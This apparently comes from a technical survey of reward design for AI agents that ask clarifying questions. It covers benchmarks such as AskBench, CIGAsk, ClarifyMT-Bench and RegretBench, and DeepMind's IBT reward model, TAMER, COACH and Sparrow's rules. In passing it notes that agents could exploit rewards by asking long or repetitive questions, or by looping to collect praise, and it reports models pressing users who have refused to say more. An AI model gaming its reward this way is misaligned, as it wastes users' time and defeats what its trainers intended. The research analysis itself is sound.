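Contrasting actions, such as asking and answering, doesn't teach the model what to ask. One question in PACIFIC is about the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" and "Which period are you asking about?" are the same action, but only the second is likely to get the user to specify the year. Li and colleagues show an example in which a model asked the vague question, the user rephrased the original request, and the model gave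 a wrong figure.

### Scoring what the question targets

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a benchmark and training method that starts with exam questions that have known answers. A language model removes details that the answer depends on. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a question about a patient with chest pain. The same model lists the details it removed, and the list becomes a rubric for judging clarifying questions.

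During training, a larger language model plays both the user and the judge. It reveals only what the trained model asks for, and at each turn before the last it assigns a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer too early | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that targets nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of the missing items | 1.0 |

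At the last turn, the reward is 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one, and −2.0 for another question. Under the DeepMind rule, a question about the patient's diet would arguably count as relevant to a diagnosis, but here it carries a penalty of 0.8 unless diet is on the list.

The researchers chose these numbers by hand, and some are debatable. The formula counts the items that the latest question targets, whether or not the user has already supplied them. If training adds up the rewards over a conversation, a model that asks about four missing items one at a time receives 3.2, while a model that covers all four in a single question receives only 1.0, even though the first conversation is more tiresome for the user. Zhao and colleagues track redundant questions when they evaluate models, but the reward has no term for them.

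The scale is also designed for requests that lack information, so it has no entry for an unnecessary question. People supply the original exam questions, the answers to them and the size of each reward, while language models write the rubrics, play the user and judge the replies.

A variant of the benchmark leaves the facts intact but adds a confident false claim, such as a faulty step in a calculation. The model must point out the mistake before it answers. So a question isn't always the right response to a defective request. If the setter asks for the red ball in a room that has only a white one, the agent might do better to tell her there is no red ball.

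### Scoring the quality of the question

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the relevance label, but uses an AI judge instead of a human rater. Its agent books hotels, restaurants and trains for a simulated user. A language model scores each question the agent asks for relevance, clarity, specificity, logical connection to the dialogue and whether it moves the task forward. The agent also earns reward for putting its private reasoning and its question inside the correct markers. The reward does not depend on whether the booking succeeds.

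Even so, the booking success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A model that asks early which of two hotels the user wants can avoid several turns of correction later.

Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to ask at all, and the judge's detailed scores may have contributed little. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the agent with DPO on pairs of dialogues, one that succeeded with a clarifying question and one that omitted the question and failed. With this contrast, which resembles ACT's, the agent reached 45.7% success, a difference well within the reported variation.

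The researchers also trained the agent on dialogues they had deliberately made ambiguous, and the tests used the same collection of booking tasks. The reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions, and the researchers acknowledge that in other settings an agent could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. The markers increase the incentive to ask, because an agent that reasons but asks nothing gets only partial credit for format. People wrote the judging criteria and chose the dialogues from which a language model generated 25,000 training examples, but no person labelled the questions.

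Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, tested a reward for judged quality more directly. They attached a small question-asking model to customer service agents and trained two versions of it. One was rewarded when an AI judge rated its question highly. The other was rewarded when the user's reply raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal, and received no reward when it didn't ask a question.

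| | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Reward for judged quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Reward for information | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Both versions trained on retail tasks and did equally well on them. On airline tasks, which were new to them, the kind of questions a judge had rated well did more harm than good. There were only 50 airline tasks, though, so the gap between 8.0% and 17.3% amounts to fewer than five tasks in a run and could easily shrink in a repeat. Stronger evidence is that the version that learned from a judge asked more than twice as many questions as the other but completed no more retail tasks.

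### Scoring what the reply reveals

Li and colleagues combine a reward for information with a label for ambiguity, in a method called CIGAsk. The letters CIG stand for counterfactual information gain. After the user replies to a question, a frozen copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is with the reply and without it. The gain is

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

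If the reply makes no difference, the gain is zero, however relevant the question sounded. The copy stays frozen so that the measure doesn't shift as the model learns. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, it ended up asking questions about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

The two-ball example shows how this measure differs from a relevance label. With even odds, a clear reply raises the probability of the right ball from 0.5 to 1, a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. With odds of 95 to 5, the setter usually confirms the agent's belief, for a gain of 0.05, and occasionally corrects it, for a gain of 3. The average gain is about 0.20, or 0.15 if each gain is capped at 2, as Li and colleagues do. With the cap, the question's value is more than three quarters lower than at even odds, but its relevance label wouldn't change.

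But much of that difference disappears in training. The method samples five conversations for each request and compares a question's gain with the gains of other questions about the same request. This favours "Which period are you asking about?" over "Could you provide more context?", but it teaches the model little about whether the request needed a question. Gain also includes no penalty for asking, even when the question is nearly useless.

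A separate bonus covers the decision to ask. If a request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for answering without asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing for answering. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and then removed each part in turn. The results below are for PACIFIC, where F1 measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

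| Reward, besides answer quality | F1 | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the clarifying questions. Information gain improves the answers with or without the bonus. Li and colleagues quote an F1 of 0.681 for ACT, but ACT used a different base model and test procedure, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. The CIGAsk figures come from one training run per version.

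Most of the model's questions may be unnecessary, even though it asks them on 87% of ambiguous requests and only 26% of clear ones. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, the model asks questions on roughly 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones in every 100, so about three in five of those requests need no question. The simulated user answers every question accurately and never gets annoyed, but a person working through a table of accounts might tolerate fewer.

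For CIGAsk, people supply the correct answer to each request and label whether the request is ambiguous. The researchers warn that the bonus reflects the annotators' idea of ambiguity, so the model may treat people unevenly if they phrase things differently. For example, a request that seems vague to an outsider may be clear to accountants.

### Do models ask too little or too much?

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that models tend to answer too soon. Their benchmark has 6,120 short dialogues that start with an ambiguous request. At each turn, the model must either ask or answer, and the benchmark specifies which is right. Language models generated most of the material, and two people checked it. On a sample, they agreed on which items to keep 86% of the time (kappa 0.60).

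The test is unusual because it includes difficult users. Some users reply precisely to a clarifying question, but others are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves, state something false or refuse to explain. After a precise reply or a refusal, the model should normally answer, because it either has the information it needs or won't get it. After the other four kinds of reply, it should normally ask again. The table shows how often three of the ten models chose the right action.

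| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 77.7% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Second turn | 56.9% | 64.4% | 50.6% |
| Third turn | 55.9% | 79.7% | 20.9% |
| After a vague reply (should ask) | 81.9% | 95.5% | 36.5% |
| After a precise reply (should answer) | 69.2% | 48.7% | 96.6% |
| After a refusal (should answer) | 40.7% | 14.5% | 72.9% |

Qwen answers too soon. It asks readily at the start and then stops, whatever the user has said. Gemini asks too often, continuing about half the time after a precise reply and about 85% of the time after the user has refused to say more. Luo and colleagues' figures for refusals show that most of these models also press users who have declined to explain, although the paper describes a consistent bias towards answering early.

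The benchmark's design favours asking. Another question is the correct choice for four of the six kinds of user, so a program that always asked would choose correctly about 67% of the time at that stage. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.2% and Qwen 57.9%. The scoring also penalises a question only when the benchmark's correct choice is to answer.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark that does deduct points for questions. A model may ask up to five questions before it commits to one meaning of an ambiguous request. It gets 1 for the right meaning and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark then subtracts an amount for every token, or piece of a word, that the model produces, and adds penalties for faults such as questions that don't address the ambiguity or that come after the meaning is clear. This is close to the calculation for the two balls,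 with c made up of the deduction for length and the penalties for bad questions.

| | Found the right meaning | Questions asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |

Models differ in whether they ask too many clarifying questions or too few. K2-Think V2 asked more than three times as many as GPT-4.1 but interpreted slightly fewer requests correctly. Llama 4 Scout did as well as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions. K2-V2 hardly ever asked a question and was usually wrong.

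The reward of −4.24 exaggerates how much K2-Think V2 over-asks. Its penalty per question is about twelve times GPT-4.1's, so most of its total penalty comes from the length of its turns rather than their number. A user who reads only a short question at the end of a long computation wouldn't feel that length in the same way, so the count of 4.08 questions is the better measure of the burden on her.

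The benchmark is named after regret, the reward that a model loses relative to a reference planner. The planner is a program that knows the possible meanings and picks its questions accordingly. Ta and colleagues divide this loss by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, so 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means that it did no better than answering immediately. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58, and Llama 4 Scout 0.97. Scout's questions found the right meaning often enough, but asking them took away almost as much reward as it added.

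Uncooperative users made asking less worthwhile, as the formula with q predicts. When the simulated user became vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.98 questions per request, up from 1.07, but its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. With a contradictory user, it asked 2.33 questions and did no better. ClarifyMT-Bench would count many of those extra questions as correct, because its rule is to ask again after a vague or contradictory reply.

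GPT-4.1 looks hasty in ClarifyMT-Bench, where it chose correctly on barely more than half of the later turns, but close to the best available in RegretBench, where it asked roughly one question before committing. The requests and users differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of the contrast probably comes from how much each benchmark counts a question against the agent. Someone who labels an agent's utterances has to make the same decision, if only by deciding how much patience to expect of the user.

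Neither benchmark includes requests that were clear from the start. RegretBench also leaves out any request with one overwhelmingly likely meaning, and treats the meanings of each remaining request as equally likely. It therefore has many cases like the two balls with even odds but none with odds of 95 to 5, where an agent that had learned to ask relevant questions would be most likely to waste the user's time.

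## How do positive and negative marks become a reward model?

DeepMind's inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model turns the raters' marks into a utility for every moment of an episode, including new episodes that no rater will watch. The network takes in what the solver has seen and read from the start of the episode to moment t and outputs the utility U(t). Raters never give a utility themselves, but the network learns to make U(t) rise across their positive marks and fall across their negative ones.

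### The loss for a pair of moments

An appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the training procedure as a short algorithm. The algorithm goes through the pairs of moments in one marked episode, each with an earlier moment t1 and a later moment t2. Each pair has a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, which depends on the marks between t1 and t2.

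| Marks between t1 and t2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log sigmoid(U(t2) − U(t1)) |
| Only negative | −log sigmoid(U(t1) − U(t2)) |
| None | C × (U(t2) − U(t1))² |
| Both positive and negative | None: the algorithm skips the pair |

The first two rows apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments of one episode. The sigmoid gives the predicted probability of the rater's actual preference, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two utilities are equal, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. After a positive mark, the loss is 0.05 if the later moment's utility is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3. The gradient on the utilities is proportional to the probability the network gave to the wrong choice, so training corrects badly ranked pairs strongly and well-ranked pairs very little.

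The term in the third row penalizes changes in utility during stretches without marks. Suppose the utility should rise by 1.2 when the agent asks a good question, but half of the rise comes early, while the agent is still looking around. The change during the unmarked stretch then adds C × 0.36 to the loss, and the loss for the moments just before and after the question goes up from 0.26 to 0.44. Minimizing both terms moves the rise towards the question, so the agent is rewarded for asking rather than for looking around. The constant C sets the weight of the penalty on unmarked stretches, but the team's list of training settings doesn't include its value.

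The drawback of this penalty for speech is that the algorithm can't distinguish an utterance that a rater forgot to mark from an uneventful second, so it trains the network to treat both as making no difference.

The paper's main text prints the loss differently, as an equation that has no minus sign, reverses the order of the two utilities and omits the term for unmarked stretches. Minimising it would still raise the preferred moment's utility above the other's, but the push would be weakest on pairs the network ranks wrongly and strongest on pairs it already ranks correctly. This looks like a notation error, since the appendix's algorithm has the usual form.

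### The ball and the box

In the raters' example dialogue about putting a ball in a box, the agent's question "The white or the red one?" has a positive mark. After the setter answers, the agent says "Three beds", which has a negative mark. Suppose a partly trained network gives a utility of 0 after the instruction, 1.2 after the question, 1.2 after the setter's answer and −0.3 after "Three beds". These numbers are invented, but we can calculate the losses from them.

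| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks between | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the instruction | After the question | Positive | 0.26 |
| After the instruction | After the setter's answer | Positive | 0.26 |
| After the question | After the setter's answer | None | 0 |
| After the question | After "Three beds" | Negative | 0.20 |
| After the setter's answer | After "Three beds" | Negative | 0.20 |
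| After the instruction | After "Three beds" | Both | Skipped |

The first loss is −log sigmoid(1.2). Each loss of 0.20 is −log sigmoid(1.5), because the utility falls by 1.5. If the network had wrongly given the question a utility of −1.2, the first loss would have been 1.46, and training would have pushed that utility up.

The algorithm skips the last pair because the rater never compared those two moments. She thought the question helped and the remark about beds did harm, but she didn't say whether the exchange as a whole left the setter better off.

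Real episodes contain far more than four moments. The agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* receives 3.75 observations a second, so a five-minute episode has 1,125 moments and more than 630,000 pairs. A single mark affects many of these comparisons, particularly if no mark of the opposite sign is nearby. A slightly late click matters little, because most pairs lie on either side of the mark anyway.

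### From utility to reward

The agent's reward for a step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t+1) − U(t).

If each message counts as one step, the agent receives 1.2 for its question, 0 while the setter answers and −1.5 for "Three beds". The total is −0.3, which is the final utility minus the initial one. The same holds for an episode of any length, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

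[U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(T) − U(T−1)] = U(T) − U(0).

An agent therefore can't collect reward by repeatedly picking up a ball and putting it down, provided the utility returns to its old level whenever the ball returns to its old place. But the utility may not return, because it depends on the whole episode so far, not just on where the ball is now. Under their rule, raters give a second relevant question a positive mark as readily as the first, so the network may learn to raise the utility both times, even if the second answer adds nothing. The rewards would still add up to the final utility minus the initial one, but the final utility would be too high.

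The DeepMind team discounted later rewards, multiplying them by 0.96 for each step of delay. If each step is one observation, at 3.75 observations a second, a reward keeps half its weight after about 4.5 seconds, 22% after ten seconds and about 0.01% after a minute.

Suppose the agent says "Three beds" ten seconds after its question. Counting from the question, the discounted total is 1.2 − 0.22 × 1.5, or about 0.9, while the undiscounted total is −0.3. Discounting seems fair here, since asking about the ball didn't make the agent talk about beds. It is less helpful when the agent gives a false answer and the problem only becomes apparent a minute later, because almost none of the penalty counts against the answer.

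Discounting also means that the utilities in between no longer cancel. If γ is the discount factor, the total becomes

−U(0) + (1 − γ)[U(1) + γU(2) + … + γ^(T−2) U(T−1)] + γ^(T−1) U(T).

Every later utility now has a positive weight, so the agent gains by reaching a high utility early and staying there. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for language agents and illustrates it with short attempts that all end at a utility of 1. With a discount factor of 0.96, the discounted sum is 1 for an attempt whose utility is 1 at all three steps, 0.92 for one that reaches 1 only at the last step, and 0.96 for one that reaches 1, drops to 0 and recovers. DeepMind's formula has no γ inside the difference. If the reward were γU(t+1) − U(t), with the same γ as in the sum, the middle terms would cancel again.

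In that work, a ready-made language model, rather than a person, judges how far an agent has got along a list of milestones. The agent is rewarded for changes in its progress and for finishing the task. In two text-based simulations, of household chores and school science, this raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone. The results favour rewarding progress, but they don't isolate its effect, because the agents rewarded for progress also received separate credit for each step, while the outcome-only agents received one verdict for a whole attempt.

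### The network and its starting point

DeepMind built the reward model from the same parts as the agent. Convolutional layers pick out visual features in the camera image, and a table turns each piece of a word into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, combines the two. Its output goes to an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. A small final network reduces the result to one number, the utility.

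The network needs its memory to judge speech. If the agent walks through a room and then says "Two", the network can check the count only if it still has some record of the chairs the agent passed. In the 2021 agent, the setter's latest message stays in the input only until she types another. If the reward model reads text the same way, "The red one" replaces "Put the ball in the box", and the network must retain the earlier instruction to detect that "Three beds" is irrelevant to it.

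The team started this network with parameters copied from an agent that had already learned by imitation, so the reward model began with some ability to connect words such as "purple rocket" with what was on the screen. They then trained it on the IBT loss and two auxiliary losses, all weighted equally. The auxiliary losses are extra training tasks meant to improve what the network learns.

One auxiliary loss was behavioural cloning. Besides estimating utility, the reward model had to predict what human solvers did next in recordings of two people playing. This can help it judge behaviour, because a network that can predict what a competent person would do or say has a basis for detecting when an agent does something else. Behavioural cloning also provides a target at every moment, whereas a single rater leaves roughly one mark for every hundred observations.

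The other exercise was to match images with text. The network had to tell whether an image and a message came from the same episode. For a batch of B episodes, the researchers made mismatches by shifting the messages along by one, so that the images of episode 1 went with the text of episode 2, and so on. The loss is

−(1/B) Σ [log D(image n, text n) + log(1 − D(image n, text n+1))],

where D is the probability that the network gives to a match, the sum also runs over the moments of each recording, and the last episode takes its text from the first. To do well, the network has to learn which words go with which scenes, and nobody has to label anything. The DeepMind team reports that both exercises improved the reward model, though it doesn't report by how much.

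### Mistakes made by swapping

Many of the recordings showed people or reasonably competent agents, so the researchers also created artificial negative examples. For each episode in the training data, with a probability of 0.33, they either replaced the setter's instruction with one from another episode in the batch or replaced something the solver said with another utterance from the batch. For example, an episode in which an agent correctly puts a duck on a shelf becomes an example of failure if the new instruction is to count the chairs.

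Swapping takes little effort and produces plenty of remarks like "Three beds". It also works for clarifying questions. For example, a swap can take "The white or the red one?", which is relevant to an instruction about a ball, and place it after a question about how many chairs there are, where it is irrelevant.

Swapping in other utterances from the batch is a much poorer way to teach the difference between true and false answers. Suppose that a fifth of the utterances in a batch are yes-or-no answers, half of them "Yes", and that the right answer to a question about whether there is a purple rocket is "Yes". In 80% of swaps, the replacement will be something like "Blue" or "Three", which doesn't answer the question. In 10% it will be "No", which is the kind of factual error a developer wants the network to recognise. In the remaining 10% it will be another "Yes", which is still correct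 but now serves as a negative example. The swaps therefore make "Yes" a negative example as often as "No", so they teach the network nothing about whether there is a rocket.

A random swap is more likely to produce a wrong answer when a question has many possible answers. If ten colours are equally common, a randomly chosen colour will be wrong nine times in ten. But most swaps on a question about colour bring in something that isn't a colour, and the network can reject those from the text alone. To reject "Two" when there are three chairs, it has to find and count the chairs in the image. Random swaps seldom require the network to check the image that closely, so it must learn to detect small factual errors mainly from the raters' marks.

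### Testing the model with substituted answers

The DeepMind team inspected the reward model's output on episodes it had not been trained on. In one, a setter asks for a row of yellow fruit. The reward is positive when the agent picks up a yellow fruit and when it places the fruit on the floor, and negative when it grabs a red one. The rater marked the same moments with the same signs.

For speech, the researchers took an episode in which the agent had answered a question, replaced the correct answer with other answers, and ran the reward model again. The model gave the correct answer a positive reward and the wrong answers negative rewards, with smaller penalties for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

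This is encouraging, because only the answer changed, so the change in reward must have come from the words. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the model predicts the right sign for marks it hasn't seen, or how it does on "Yes" and "No" compared with colours and numbers.

The milder penalty for plausible errors may look like a judgement that they matter less, but the loss suggests another explanation. Raters don't always agree, and from the network's limited view of an episode it can't always tell what they will do. If raters mark a certain kind of utterance negative with probability p, the loss over many such cases is smallest when the utility falls by

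log(p / (1 − p)).

At 95% the fall is about 2.9, and at 75% it is 1.1, though the penalty for unmarked stretches and the auxiliary losses will shift these values somewhat. A network can be nearly certain that a rater will reject "Three beds" as an answer to a question about a rocket, but much less certain about "No" if the rocket was small, far away or on screen for only a second. The penalty is therefore larger when the negative mark is easier to predict, and the artificial mistakes make negative marks on incoherent answers even easier to predict.

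### Predicting the marks directly

The researchers also tried an alternative without utility, replacing the last part of the reward model with an autoregressive one, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. At each time step, it gave the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. In training, it was given the rater's previous mark, and its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the rater did at that step. The starting parameters, auxiliary losses and artificial mistakes were the same as for the IBT model.

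This model produced a reward by picking one of the three outcomes at random, according to its own probabilities, and giving the agent 1, −1 or 0. An agent trained on these rewards did better than the imitation agent it started from. It did significantly worse than an agent trained with the IBT model, both on a programmed task of placing one object next to another and on recorded situations that raters judged. The team describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't explain the difference.

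One likely cause is timing. With about one mark for every hundred observations, a model that always predicts "no mark" is right 99% of the time, and to do better it has to predict the exact observation at which somebody clicked. A click half a second late puts the mark about two observations late, so a model that predicted it at the right moment would be wrong at both the observation where it predicted the mark and the one where the mark was recorded. The IBT loss mostly trains the model to predict whether the episode was better after the event than before it, which a late click seldom changes.

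Randomness in the autoregressive model's rewards may also have contributed. If that model gives a mediocre answer a 10% probability of a positive mark, the agent gets a full point for it one time in ten and usually nothing otherwise. The IBT model gives that answer the same small change in utility each time, which is easier to learn from.

### Reward, value or advantage

Before IBT, researchers had trained agents on people's positive and negative signals but disagreed about what those signals meant. The simplest view is that each signal is a reward. The agent gets 1 for a positive signal and −1 for a negative one, and tries to maximize its total over time.

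Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a problem that arises because people tend to give more positive than negative feedback. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the praise ends too, so an agent that gives weight to distant rewards may earn more by going round in circles. They call this the "positive circuits" problem. Earlier projects had mostly avoided it, perhaps without noticing, by discounting future rewards steeply. Several used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas researchers with programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% as much as an immediate one. In DeepMind's training, such a reward would count for about 86%.

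Turning the tasks into continuing ones, which don't stop at the goal, reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. The Playhouse is closer to a continuing task, since an episode goes on after the agent has put the ball in the box. The IBT model can still have the problem. If raters mark the agent each time it picks up the ball but not when it puts the ball down, the utility can rise with every repetition.

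A different view is that the signal already takes the future into account. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which is based on this idea. A person watching an agent can consider an action's long-term effects before approving or disapproving, so the feedback is a direct label for the action. TAMER learns a function H(s, a), which predicts the feedback for action a in situation s, and the agent picks the action with the highest H. It doesn't add up future feedback, so its discount factor is zero. H then serves as a value, a measure of how good an action is once its consequences are included.

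In the ball example, TAMER would learn to predict feedback of 1 for "The white or the red one?" and −1 for "Three beds", so it would choose the question. This works well if there are few actions to compare. The Playhouse agent builds its utterances from a vocabulary of 4,000 word pieces. Two pieces alone allow 16 million combinations, so the agent can't check the predicted feedback for every possible utterance. It needs a policy that produces good utterances directly, which reinforcement learning can train.

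TAMER also handles silence differently from IBT, DeepMind's algorithm. TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because she may not be paying attention or may have left. IBT uses unmarked stretches as evidence that nothing changed. That is reasonable when a rater has searched a recording for events, but TAMER's rule would be safer for utterances the rater forgot to mark.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats feedback as an advantage, the amount by which an action is better than what the agent usually does:

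A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the agent answers correctly half the time, a correct answer has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of 0.5. Once it answers correctly 99% of the time, the advantage is only 0.01, and a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will have almost stopped praising correct answers.

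In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed COACH after an experiment on how people give feedback. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds, the dog walked badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

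| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to punish it. Whether the feedback was positive or negative therefore depended on what the trainer was used to, and neither a fixed reward nor a fixed value allows for that.

DeepMind's raters may have shifted their standards in the same way. They watched skilled people as well as clumsy agents, and a rater who had just watched several people play might be less inclined to reward an agent for walking into the right room. Their marks for utterances are probably steadier, because they were told to judge whether an utterance is correct and relevant, not whether it is an improvement. A correct "Yes" should get a positive mark throughout. This suits a reward model that has to score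 an agent long after the raters have stopped marking, but it also means that the reward for easy questions doesn't shrink as the agent masters them.

### What the utility includes

In IBT, raters judge moments in one episode, as TAMER's trainers do, but the algorithm treats each mark as a preference between two versions of that episode, one longer than the other. IBT therefore doesn't fully fit any of these views. The meaning of the preference depends on what makes the longer version better.

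*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes how a person comparing two unfinished stretches of behaviour may add the reward so far to the further reward she expects from the point where each one ends. A clarifying question such as "The white or the red one?" has achieved nothing yet, but it makes the agent more likely to put the right ball in the box. DeepMind's rule gives the question a positive mark, so the utility must include expected reward as well as results so far, at least for clarifying questions.

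If the utility is the reward so far plus the value of the present situation, then its change over one step is

r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t).

Without discounting, this is the temporal-difference error, a standard measure of how much better a step went than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it is also an unbiased estimate of the advantage. A single IBT reward can therefore resemble COACH's feedback, even though DeepMind's agents add up their rewards, which COACH's agents don't need to do.

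Adding up the marks would do little harm if they were true advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the fact that later advantages average zero as long as the agent behaves as usual, so counting them towards an earlier action adds noise but no bias. Marks under DeepMind's rule don't average zero, because an agent that answers nearly every question correctly keeps collecting positive ones. An earlier utterance can therefore get some credit for correct answers it had nothing to do with. The agent's training subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which removes much of this credit if the estimate is good.

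A utility could also count only what the agent has already achieved. Zhao and colleagues define their measure of progress this way, and one of their examples is discovering a necessary clue. By that standard, the agent makes progress when it learns that the setter wants the red ball, not when it asks. In the ball example, the agent would then earn 0 for asking and 1.2 when the setter replies, so it would earn nothing if nobody answered. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, receive the reward as soon as they ask.

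### How serious was the mistake?

A negative mark does not record how serious a mistake was. A rater leaves one negative mark whether the agent says "Blue" of a green cushion or knocks the toys off a shelf. By contrast, the workers who trained the virtual dog could choose between a scolding and a mild electric shock, and COACH adds up feedback that a trainer gives several times in a row. In the IBT loss, three negative marks between two moments count the same as one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the method treats every mark as equally important.

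The rewards still differ in size because utility changes more when raters agree and when a task has more steps. These differences don't reflect a judgment about which events are more important. In the team's example of the orange duck, one instruction can earn the agent three positive marks. If each raises the utility by 1.2, the task is worth 3.6, while a correct answer to a question is worth 1.2, even though a setter might care more about the answer.

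The skipped pairs cause another problem. In the ball example, the final utility of −0.3 is the sum of a rise of 1.2 and a fall of 1.5. If raters agreed more about clarifying questions and the rise were 2, the dialogue would end at 0.5. The agent would then get a positive total even though the ball was still on the floor, and no rater would have said that the question was worth that much.

Equal marks are most troublesome for false answers that sound right. A setter who hears "Three beds" will notice the mistake immediately and can repeat the instruction. If the agent says "No" when there is a purple rocket behind the sofa, she may believe it and stop looking. The second mistake could easily do more harm, but DeepMind's reward model penalized that kind less.

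## Should correctness and relevance be one reward or several?

If a setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, and there is one, the answer "No" is relevant but false. "Three beds" is irrelevant, even if the house does have three beds. DeepMind's rule gives both replies the same negative mark, although the first should teach the agent to look around the room more carefully and the second should teach it to attend to the question.

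Raters could give two labels instead, one for each quality.

| Reply | Correct | Relevant | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| "Three beds" | 1 | 0 | Negative |
| "No" | 0 | 1 | Negative |

The agent still learns from one number per reply, so someone has to combine the labels. The usual way is a weighted sum:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × relevance.

If a single reward is a weighted average of correctness and relevance, the weights can decide which of two replies scores higher. Suppose two networks predict the labels as probabilities. A rambling but accurate reply gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for relevance, while a direct but doubtful one gets 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the doubtful reply wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If correctness has a weight of 0.6, the rambling reply wins by 0.62 to 0.54. The order changes at a correctness weight of about 0.54, and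 a developer can't determine from the labels whether the weight should be above or below that.

Adding the two labels also rewards a reply that is only correct or only relevant. With equal weights, "Three beds" and "No" each earn 0.5. The single mark works more like multiplication, where a zero for either quality makes the product zero. A developer can therefore collect the labels separately and multiply them, so that a reply must still pass on both.

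### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind also presented Sparrow the same year, a text chatbot that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good dialogue down into 23 short rules and asked raters about them one at a time. Under "be plausible", the agent should say only things that could be true. Under "stay on topic", it should give relevant information, or ask a clarifying question if the user is unclear. This is stricter about questions than the rule for DeepMind's simulated house, which accepts any relevant question.

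To collect labels on a rule, the team showed it to a rater and asked her to lead a conversation in which the agent might break it. She then said whether the agent had broken the rule. The team gathered 14,576 of these dialogues. Its training data for rules included about 27,500 ratings, with 932 for "be plausible" and 850 for "stay on topic". About a quarter of the ratings for each of these two rules reported a violation. Each label covers the whole dialogue, so it doesn't show which utterance broke the rule. A single network, the rule reward model, takes a dialogue and the text of a rule as input and predicts the rater's verdict.

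Raters also read unfinished dialogues with two to five possible replies and picked the best reply, which then became part of the dialogue. The team collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused another 23,412 from GopherCite, an earlier project on answering questions with quotations. Whenever Sparrow had searched, the raters saw the web excerpt beside the reply and judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the excerpt supported it. The question defined "plausible" as "reasonable, on topic, could be true", so this label combined correctness and relevance.

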